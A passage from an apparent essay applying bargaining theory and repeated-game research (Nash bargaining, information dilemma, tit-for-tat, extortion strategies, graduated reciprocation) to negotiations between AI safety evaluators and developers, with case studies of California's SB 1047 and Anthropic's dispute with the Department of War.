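Relying on the pledge is worse than dealing with nobody. Insisting on inspection is the best rule the honest party can follow, but it falls 25 points short of perfect knowledge over the 100 companies. Only 5 of those points are lost to the insincere companies it accepts, while the other 20 are lost by turning away 20 sincere companies that would not allow inspection. Once an honest party has a good test, it can therefore lose more by distrusting honest partners than by trusting dishonest ones. But if a single betrayal would be catastrophic, it should accept the loss of many good partners to avoid one bad one.

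Distrust can also become an unexamined habit. A commenter on Ngo's post, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, remembered a general distrust of other AI developers there. Whether or not it was justified, staff gained more status by repeating it than by proposing safety work that required the companies to cooperate. An honest partner would have had little chance to prove itself. A negotiator who doubts the other side can avoid this by telling it exactly what evidence would resolve those doubts, since a sincere company that has refused one kind of inspection may be willing to offer another.

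## Bargaining: alternatives, disclosure, questions and concessions

A trustworthy partner may still offer poor terms. The terms a party can get depend largely on each side's fallback, which Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) popularised as the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA.

### How fallbacks divide a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out conditions that a reasonable division of a deal should meet. For example, the parties should leave nothing unclaimed, and parties in identical positions should get identical shares. He proved that the only rule meeting all his conditions is to choose the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

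Suppose a group of safety researchers and an AI company can run a project worth 100 together. Without a deal, the researchers get 10 and the company gets 50. If the researchers take x from the project, they gain x − 10 and the company gains (100 − x) − 50, or 50 − x. The product of these gains, (x − 10)(50 − x), is zero when x is 10 or 50 and highest halfway between, at 30, so the researchers get 30 and the company gets 70. A quicker way to get this split is to subtract both fallbacks from 100, which leaves 40, and give each side its fallback plus half of that.

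| Researchers' fallback | Company's fallback | Gain from dealing | Researchers get | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

If the researchers raise their fallback to 30, they get 40 and the company 60, although nobody's contribution to the project has changed. Each extra point of fallback brings them half a point in the deal. Lowering the company's fallback by 20 has the same effect. A large customer could lower it by refusing to buy any model that outsiders haven't tested.

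The economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in the 1980s that the kind of fallback matters too. In a model where two equally patient parties take turns making offers, they split the 100 evenly unless one of them could do better by leaving. A researcher with a job offer worth 30 would rather take 50 than leave, so the company can ignore the offer. But income that continues during the talks makes it easier to wait, so it raises the researcher's share, much as Nash's rule predicts. A year of independent funding may therefore strengthen a researcher's bargaining position more than a mediocre job offer would.

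Researchers can improve their fallback by negotiating with two developers at once, keeping their present jobs until the new contract is signed, or raising money from a foundation with no stake in the developer. An evaluator can design its tests to run on models whose weights anyone can download, so that it has publishable work even if the developer refuses access. Evaluators can also agree on minimum terms, which makes it harder for a developer to replace a demanding evaluator with a compliant one. Researchers need to take these steps before they move city or build software for one developer's systems, because after that they are exposed to a hold-up.

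### The information dilemma

Negotiators can often make a deal more valuable by trading things they care about less for things they care about more. Suppose an evaluator and a developer have to settle whether the evaluator may examine a model's internals and who chooses the testing dates. Getting its way on the internals is worth 70 points to the evaluator, and getting its way on the dates is worth 30. The developer's priorities are the reverse. If they compromise halfway on both questions, each gets 50 points, but if the evaluator may examine the internals and the developer chooses the dates, each gets 70.

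To find that trade, they need to know each other's priorities. But suppose the evaluator reveals that it cares most about the internals, and the developer falsely claims to care just as much about them. The developer might then get its way on the dates while conceding only half of the access. The evaluator would get 35 points and the developer 85. The table shows the evaluator's points first.

| | Developer reveals its priorities | Developer hides them |
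|---|---|---|
| Evaluator reveals its priorities | 70, 70 | 35, 85 |
| Evaluator hides them | 85, 35 | 50, 50 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. Keith Murnighan, Linda Babcock, Leigh Thompson and Madan Pillutla named the problem in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (1999) and studied it in experiments that varied the negotiators' experience, how much money they could earn, and how much the two sides could gain by trading across issues.

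Whether disclosure hurts a negotiator depends largely on what they reveal. In experiments that Thompson published in 1991, pairs reached better joint agreements when even one member shared or asked for information about priorities, and those who shared it did no worse than their partners. Telling a developer that access matters more than dates helps it find a trade, but telling it the worst terms one would accept mainly helps it offer those terms.

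Kathleen O'Connor and Peter Carnevale examined a more deliberate trick in *A Nasty but Effective Negotiation Strategy* (1997). Participants bargained over several issues, and on one of them both sides wanted the same outcome. A negotiator who realised this could pretend to want something else, then give way and ask for a real concession in return. About 28% of negotiators misrepresented their interests on the shared issue, either by stating a false preference or by letting their partner's mistaken belief stand. Those who used the trick got better results.

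A developer could do the same to an evaluator. Suppose both want testing in May, before a launch. The developer says May is inconvenient and asks for July, then reluctantly agrees to May in exchange for free use of the evaluator's test software. The trick is much riskier if the developer doesn't yet know what the evaluator wants, because an evaluator that preferred July would accept it. The two sides can remove most of the temptation by writing down their priorities separately and exchanging the lists at the same time.

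### Direct questions

Maurice Schweitzer and Rachel Croson tested another defence, asking direct questions, in *Curtailing Deception* (1999). Participants knew about a problem that weakened their own bargaining position. None of them volunteered this information if the other side didn't ask, but when asked directly, 61% told the truth and 39% lied.

Asking the question therefore led most people who would have stayed silent about the problem to disclose it, and the rest to lie. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 developers whether their model has a serious problem, 50 of them are hiding one, and they behave like the people in the experiment. About 30 of those 50 admit the problem and 20 deny it, while the other 50 truthfully deny having one. A developer that denies having a problem then has a 28% chance of hiding one, compared with 50% before the question. So a denial is some evidence that there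 is no problem, but it would be wrong to treat it as proof.

The wording of a question also matters. Julia Minson, Nicole Ruedy and Schweitzer later had people play the seller of a used iPod with a history of crashing. Only 8% mentioned the crashes when the buyer asked, "What can you tell me about it?" The figure was 61% for "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" and 89% for "What problems does it have?" The last question assumes that problems exist, so a seller can't avoid the subject without plainly lying.

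An evaluator worried that a developer is withholding information should therefore ask a specific question, which could be "Which tools, prompts or settings have raised this model's scores in your own tests?", rather than whether there is "anything else we should know". The developer might still mislead with a true answer, such as that its standard tests produced low scores. Todd Rogers and colleagues called this "paltering" in 2017. The evaluator can then ask whether the answer covers every test the developer has run, and request the answer in writing. A false written answer may give the evaluator a legal claim, while silence usually won't.

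### Concern for the other side, without giving in

Carsten De Dreu, Laurie Weingart and Seungwoo Kwon (2000) found that negotiators who try to avoid exploitation by caring only about their own result are usually making a mistake. Their paper combined 28 studies that compared selfish negotiators with ones who also cared how the other side did. The second group argued less, solved more problems together and reached better joint results, but only if they were also reluctant to yield.

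The earlier example of the evaluator and developer shows why both attitudes help. If the evaluator dislikes conflict and accepts the first tolerable offer, the two may settle for 50 points each and never discover that 70 each was possible. If the evaluator instead insists on proper access to the internals but doesn't mind how the developer benefits, they have to keep looking until they find the trade. De Dreu and colleagues' main result concerns the joint outcome, so it doesn't show that a caring but stubborn negotiator will get a fair share from a selfish one.

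Most participants in such experiments are students who play an assigned role for about an hour. Negotiations over AI can last months and involve lawyers, reputations and billions of dollars. The percentages may be quite different in those negotiations, but the experiments still support fairly definite advice on how an honest party should bargain.

An evaluator should never lie, even about its fallback. Its business depends on its credibility, and if a developer catches it inventing a rival offer, readers have reason to doubt its test reports too. But it doesn't have to answer every question, and can truthfully reply, "We don't discuss our other offers."

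An honest party should share its priorities a little at a time, in exchange for the other side's, and stop if it gets nothing back. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering each move in kind, applies the same idea to a whole relationship. Information about serious danger to other people is an exception. A researcher who finds that a model can help someone build a weapon shouldn't hold back the warning to get a better contract.

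An honest party should ask direct questions and keep a record of the answers. After a meeting, it can email the other side a summary of what each person promised and ask for corrections. The email also helps the other side if it is honest, because its staff may have misunderstood the agreement.

Finally, the evaluator should attach a condition to every concession. If it offers to move the tests to July without asking for anything in return, the developer may accept and ask for more. If it instead says, "We can move the tests to July if you confirm access to the internals by 1 June", the developer has a reason to act, and the offer lapses if it doesn't. If the evaluator doubts the developer will do its part, it can ask the developer to go first.

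### The amendments to California's SB 1047

Setting conditions on a concession is harder in politics, where the people who ask for it often can't deliver what the other side wants in return. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and, from 2026, hire outside auditors.

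OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. In August, legislators made many of the changes Anthropic and others had asked for. They dropped plans for a new state agency to oversee frontier models and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. They limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. They also changed the legal standard for model safety from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

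Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain and still had some concerns. OpenAI continued to oppose the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

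Supporters of the bill can see this as an example of the risk of making concessions without conditions. They gave up the new agency and much of the power to act before a disaster, and the bill still did not become law. The largest companies kept lobbying against the weaker version. Anthropic had offered its support in exchange for amendments, but gave only cautious approval after getting many of them.

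The companies and some legislators can reply that the amendments improved the bill. A vague standard backed by criminal penalties might have punished honest mistakes, and many critics besides the big developers had complained about it. Anthropic didn't get everything it had asked for, so it didn't owe the bill full support. The opponents had never promised to support an amended bill. The amendments may also have won votes in the legislature, and Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with the provisions legislators removed.

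The second account fits the public record better on exploitation, because no company is known to have promised support, received what it asked for and then opposed the bill. But the first account is right that the bargaining was weak. Wiener could have asked Anthropic for a signed letter of support, to be released the day legislators adopted an agreed list of changes. Even a signed letter would not have bound Newsom, who held the veto and had made no promise. An advocate bargaining with companies over a bill should find out what the governor wants before making concessions to anyone else.

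Later laws partly support both accounts. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Advocates eventually got binding rules, but much narrower ones than they had first sought.

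### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had much more to bargain with in its dispute with the US Department of War (the Defense Department's name since September 2025). Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down.

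In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

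Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also thought the law had not kept up with surveillance, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

The Department also feared being held up by a supplier it depended on. After the US raid in January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether Claude had been used. Anthropic called this a routine inquiry. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael worried the software might refuse to work in the next operation. He said the Department's leaders realised they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another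 alternative". Until shortly before the break, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work.

### What a rival's readiness did to Anthropic's leverage

Nash's rule shows why the Department wanted a second supplier. The figures below are invented and again assume that the deal is worth 100 and that Anthropic's other customers give it a fallback of 40.

| Situation | Anthropic's fallback | Department's fallback | Anthropic gets | Department gets |
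|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude is the only model available | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| A rival is ready to sign | 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| A rival is ready and the Department threatens a blacklist | 10 | 50 | 30 | 70 |

In this example, Anthropic loses 20 points because a rival is ready to sign, even if the rival never does. It loses another 15 because the blacklist threat makes refusing worse. Nash's rule also assumes that the parties can divide everything, but Anthropic would not trade away its two bans. Once another company was willing to accept the Department's wording, there may have been no contract that both Anthropic and the Department preferred to walking away.

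Michael was already looking for replacements. Hvylya, citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that he contacted Sam Altman at least two days before OpenAI's deal, but that OpenAI lacked the accreditation for the classified systems where the military used Claude. President Trump gave the Department six months to phase Claude out, and Ma reported in March that the military was still using it in the war with Iran. Hegseth's remark about "many other vendors" therefore made the Department's immediate fallback sound stronger than it was. A negotiator who hears such a claim should ask how long the replacement would take and what would happen in the meantime.

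Anthropic had also strengthened the Department's fallback by repeatedly offering to help move the military to another supplier. The offers weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, but they were strong evidence that the company did not intend to exploit the Department's dependence, since a company with that aim would have made leaving as hard as possible.

OpenAI announced its agreement hours after the deadline passed. The contract language published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows use "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so the limit depends largely on a policy that the Department writes. OpenAI argued that its protections were stronger than Anthropic's because it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of the safety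 software and have its own cleared staff involved. It also said the contract ties the Department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, but in the published text only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date that clearly fixes which version applies.

A US official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* said that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) that the compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Both statements could be true, because OpenAI was willing to rely on existing law and its own technical controls, while Anthropic wanted the contract itself to forbid the two uses.

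Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out that the first version of OpenAI's contract did not explicitly prohibit collecting Americans' publicly available information, which had been a sticking point for Anthropic. Altman conceded that the rushed deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026). On March 2, OpenAI and the Department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. So the Department was willing to accept stricter terms than it had first agreed with OpenAI, though by then it had already moved to blacklist Anthropic.

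OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute. It asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve things with Anthropic, and it opposed the supply chain designation. But it has not published any term that made its signature depend on these requests. A conditional offer, such as signing only if the Department withdrew the threat against Anthropic, would have protected Anthropic's leverage and perhaps OpenAI's in later talks, but it might also have lost OpenAI the contract.

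### How the courts ruled

The Department carried out its threat under two laws, and Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But in March, Amodei had written in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of Anthropic's customers were unaffected. Anthropic was able to refuse because it had that commercial business to fall back on.

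On August 27, Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government.

Written records mattered a great deal. In a memorandum dated March 2, Michael called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On March 4, after Hegseth had formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found the two hard to reconcile. Michael also wrote in the memorandum that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in military operations. He later traced this claim to a December meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company for any exception to its bans. Lin found no evidence that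 Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. A written summary after that meeting might have settled what the company was offering.

The Department made its own accusation of bad faith when Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic was "leveraging DOW's ongoing good faith negotiations for Anthropic's own public relations". During the talks, Amodei did publish an essay and give an interview on AI weapons and surveillance. But Hegseth had also publicly dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Lin noted that both sides had aired their views.

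On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as covering any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good motives. The judges found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for its views on regulation. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case.

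Even a successful lawsuit would have come late. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, so Anthropic remained blacklisted while the court considered the case. On October 13, the company asked the full court to rehear it. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

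Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation. If the ruling stands, a supplier deciding whether to refuse an essential term will have to count possible blacklisting as part of its fallback. OpenAI and xAI would also have less leverage the next time the Department wants to change their contracts.

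## Building trust step by step

The prospect of another deal can protect a party that has little leverage in the current one. If an evaluator and a developer expect to work together on every new model, a developer that breaks its word in March may get no help from the evaluator in September. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a player a better result than cooperating, but when the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its choices on what the other did before.

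### Axelrod's tournaments and tit-for-tat

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists for computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. He received 14, added one that moved at random, and had every pair play 200 rounds. The winner was tit-for-tat, the shortest program, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Tit-for-tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first tournament.

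Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match. It won the tournaments on total points because it got 3 a round with every program that cooperated and never finished more than 5 points behind any other. Axelrod credited four qualities in *The Evolution of Co-operation*, his 1984 book on the tournaments: tit-for-tat avoids unnecessary conflict, responds to provocation, forgives afterwards, and is clear enough for the other player to adapt to it.

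How well tit-for-tat resists exploitation depends on w, the chance that each round will lead to another. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3 points every round, for an expected total of 3 + 3w + 3w² + ... = 3/(1 − w). One that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). One that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²). No other strategy beats the best of these three, because tit-for-tat reacts only to its opponent's last move.

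| Chance of another round (w) | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.60 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.67 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.90 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating does at least as well as constant defection once w, the probability of another round, reaches one half. It does at least as well as alternating between defection and cooperation only if 3(1 + w) is at least 5, so w must be at least two thirds. At that level, the game lasts three rounds on average. If a developer expects to need an evaluator only once or twice, the threat of tit-for-tat won't keep it honest.

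Repetition also helps honest parties in a mixed population. In the one-shot game, defectors earned more than cooperators however many of each there were. When w is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players get 30 each and two defectors get 10 each. If a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it gets 9 and the defector gets 14. If a share q of the population plays tit-for-tat, those players average 9 + 21q and defectors average 10 + 4q, so tit-for-tat does better once q exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. A few careful evaluators and developers can therefore do better than the defectors around them, provided they meet each other often enough.

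Tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, was not among the top performers when Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through 45,600 tournaments, some with random errors or an uncertain number of rounds. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, they report that no strategy did well everywhere. Successful strategies were a little envious and sometimes clever, contrary to Axelrod's advice, and cooperated about as often as the other players. They still avoided defecting first when matches were long or free of errors. However, an evaluator needs to keep one developer from cheating it, and the two-thirds threshold still applies to that goal. The study instead ranked strategies against one another, and an evaluator doesn't need to outscore every other evaluator.

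### How often to forgive

Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes will cooperate for as long as they play. But if one defects by accident, the other copies the defection, and they take turns punishing each other until another accident breaks the pattern. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the accidents are. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 for those outcomes, each player averages 2.25 instead of 3.

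*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that a player can repair most of this damage, without inviting exploitation, by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Suppose both sides expect a long relationship and the player forgives each defection with probability g. An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the player forgives it and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4g. This is at most 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, as long as g is at most one half. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 in each round when it defects and an average of 3g when it cooperates, for an overall average of (5 + 3g)/2. This is at most 3 only if g is at most one third.

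A player can therefore forgive about one defection in three before the other player gains by cheating occasionally. If 1% of moves go wrong by accident, two players who forgive at this rate average 2.97 points each. When the relationship may end sooner, the highest safe rate is 1 − 2/(3w), which is about one in four when w is 0.9 and zero when w is two thirds. At that point, even strict tit-for-tat is only just enough to deter cheating.

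People respond to generosity in a similar way. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that accidental errors reduced cooperation when a person's partner followed strict tit-for-tat. A partner could overcome this effect by giving back slightly more than they had received.

An evaluator might lose access to a model over a weekend because an engineer closed the wrong account. If the evaluator assumes bad faith and holds back its results, it may start a feud over a mistake. Asking what happened and checking the answer is better than forgiving at random. But the evaluator shouldn't let the developer know that it will always overlook a certain kind of lapse, or the developer can commit that lapse without consequence.

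### Extortion by a partner that mostly cooperates

A strategic actor can use repetition too. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can claim a fixed, larger share of the gains, whatever the other player does. Each player's gain is its average score minus the 1 point it would get if both always defected. With one of their strategies, a player gains three times as much as the other. A player using these strategies needs to remember only the last round.

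| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the other player always defects, both players average 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the other player averages 1.91. Their gains over 1 are therefore 2.73 and 0.91. A player who thinks only about its own score should therefore cooperate, and the more it does so, the more the extortioner earns.

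A developer could do something similar by keeping about two thirds of its promises to an evaluator that keeps all of its own. Each lapse might have a plausible excuse, and the evaluator would still be better off than if both stopped cooperating. The evaluator would have to add up what each side had delivered over a year or more to notice the pattern.

Whether to resist depends on whether the extortioner will change its strategy. In this example, if the evaluator refuses to cooperate, it loses 0.91 points a round and the developer loses 2.73. A developer that notices the loss may offer fairer terms. But Press and Dyson point out that if the extortioner's strategy is fixed, resistance only lowers both players' scores.

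Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 60 students, who each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent it was. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they encouraged cooperation but never aimed to earn more than the student. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but only 19 to 21 cents a round, while the generous ones earned about 24 cents. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones, even though cooperating more would have earned them more money in both cases.

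*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) raised the possibility that those students had too little time to learn. In its longer experiments, people knew they were playing a computer, and extortion earned more than generosity. This fits Press and Dyson's reasoning, since nobody can shame or teach a fixed program. An evaluator that resists a developer should therefore make sure someone with the authority to change the developer's conduct knows why it is resisting.

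Competition can also make extortioners resist punishment. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played against each other, and in some games the higher scorer received a bonus. Extortioners in those games refused to change when their partners punished them, while players in games without the bonus tended to be generous. AI developers compete for investors and customers who reward whoever is ahead, so an evaluator shouldn't count on punishment alone to make a developer act fairly.

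Extortion can fail over time because too many players adopt it. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied populations in which players copy whoever is doing well. As extortion spreads, extortioners meet each other more often and end up in permanent mutual defection. Generous players punish defection only mildly and never beat an opponent, but they do very well with each other. Generous players replaced extortioners in all but very small populations. When players could adopt any strategy based on the last round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

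A generous player could survive in a large population only if, when cooperation slipped, its opponent lost at least about half as much as the generous player did. Stewart and Plotkin later found that selfish strategies could do better when the payoffs varied, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness*. Generosity is therefore more likely to succeed among hundreds of research groups than among frontier developers, who are few and whose potential gains change with each model.

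### Splitting a project into stages

Negotiators can turn a single exchange into a repeated game by splitting it into stages. For example, suppose an evaluator has promised a developer ten sets of tests in return for access to the developer's models. If the evaluator hands over all ten at once, the developer can keep them and withdraw access. Handing over a few at a time limits the evaluator's risk to those few.

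The safe size of each stage depends on the payoffs. Suppose the developer gets 3 points for each test set when it keeps its side of the deal and 5 when it cheats, and the evaluator stops dealing with it after being cheated. By cheating, the developer gains 2 extra points for every set in the current stage but loses 3 for every set in later stages. It therefore has no reason to cheat as long as the later stages together contain at least two thirds as many sets as the current one.

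With stages of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 2 sets, every stage except the last passes this test. Stages of 1, 2 and 7 would give a strategic developer a reason to behave well twice and then take seven sets. Starting small exposes careless or impatient cheats while little is at stake, but a patient one will wait for the most valuable stage. The evaluator should therefore raise the stakes gradually and avoid leaving that stage until the end.

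The evaluator should also respond promptly. If it reacts to a defection in the next round, a 50% chance that the game continues is enough to deter constant defection. If it takes one round longer, the developer gets 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the chance has to be at least 71%. If it takes four rounds longer, the chance has to be at least 87%. An evaluator that saves its grievances for a yearly meeting loses much of the protection that repeated dealing offers. It should reward cooperation promptly too, so that the developer can see that the next tests arrived because it provided access.

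Finally, the evaluator should announce its rule before the first stage. It could write, "We will send the next set within a week of each agreed period of access. If access stops, we will pause until you restore it." A developer that knows the rule can't reasonably mistake the pause for hostility, and its managers can tell their engineers what will happen if they delay access.

### Osgood's graduated reciprocation

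When two sides distrust each other, neither may be willing to go first. The psychologist Charles Osgood suggested a way out, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He wrote the book with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind.

One side announces a series of small concessions and says when it will make each one. It carries them out on schedule, in a way the other side can check, and invites a response without dictating what it should be. It continues for a while even if no response comes, which a strict tit-for-tat player would not do. If the other side reciprocates, the first side makes larger concessions. If the other side tries to take advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to undo the gain and then returns to the plan. It never gives up so much that it couldn't defend itself.

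The best-known example began on June 10, 1963, when President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Nikita Khrushchev welcomed the speech and soon said that the Soviet Union had stopped making strategic bombers. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later described these months as a test of ideas like Osgood's. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments less than a year earlier, and they had been discussing a test ban for years, so it is unclear how much the gestures achieved.

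A research group could try the same approach with a developer that cut off the group's access after a critical report. The group could announce that it will send the developer its next three reports two weeks before publication and correct any factual errors the developer finds, while keeping the final say over the text. If the developer restores some access, the group could offer to discuss its test plans too. If the developer uses the two weeks to discredit a report in advance, the group could give it only a day's notice of the next one.

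### Betrayal at the last stage

A known end date can undo this cooperation. Suppose an evaluator and a developer know that they will work together on exactly four models. On the fourth, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both do best to defect, as in the one-shot game. Since both can foresee this, cooperating on the third model can't secure cooperation on the fourth, so they defect on the third as well. The same reasoning applies to the second and then the first. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium if the players know the number of rounds.

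People rarely carry the reasoning that far. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had students play 25 games of ten rounds each. Experienced players usually cooperated until shortly before the end, but they planned to defect earlier as they played more games. In 1982, David Kreps and three colleagues had offered a reason for the early cooperation. If a player sees even a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, the player may do better by cooperating until the last few rounds. A good record in the early stages is therefore weak evidence of how a partner will behave in the last one.

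The end date of a relationship may not appear in any contract. A developer that expects its own models to replace outside testers next year may already see the relationship as nearly over, even if the evaluator hopes to continue for a decade. The evaluator should watch for signs that the developer will soon need it less.

One remedy is to withhold a final payment. In the last round, a developer gets 5 points by defecting on a cooperative evaluator and 3 by cooperating. If it has deposited 3 points that it gets back only by completing its part, cooperating brings it 6, while defecting still brings 5. Any deposit above 2 would make cooperating the better choice. A neutral third party should hold the money and judge whether the developer has earned it, because otherwise the evaluator could cheat at the end.

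Another remedy is for the two sides to agree on the next project before they finish the current one, so that neither can be sure which will be the last. This works only if both expect to gain from continuing.

Reputation helps when a relationship really is ending, because the developer will still have to deal with others. Cheating on the last stage gains it 2 points, but it then gets 1 point instead of 3 from each later partner who hears about this and refuses to cooperate. If two partners do so, the developer loses more than it gained. If only one partner in ten hears, it would need more than ten future partners before its losses exceeded its gain. Secret non-disparagement agreements like those OpenAI and Anthropic once used weaken this protection by keeping such stories from spreading. An evaluator should insist on the right to tell others whether the developer kept its promises.

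### Do binding contracts damage trust?

Deposits and schedules usually require a written contract, and some researchers have worried that contracts stop trust from developing. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested this in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002). In their experiments, people who had cooperated under a binding contract tended to credit the contract rather than each other, and their trust fell sharply when the contract was no longer available. People with non-binding contracts were more likely to conclude that their partner was trustworthy. Keeping a contract that no company would risk breaking does little to show which companies are sincere, and the same is true of signing a pledge that nearly every company signs.

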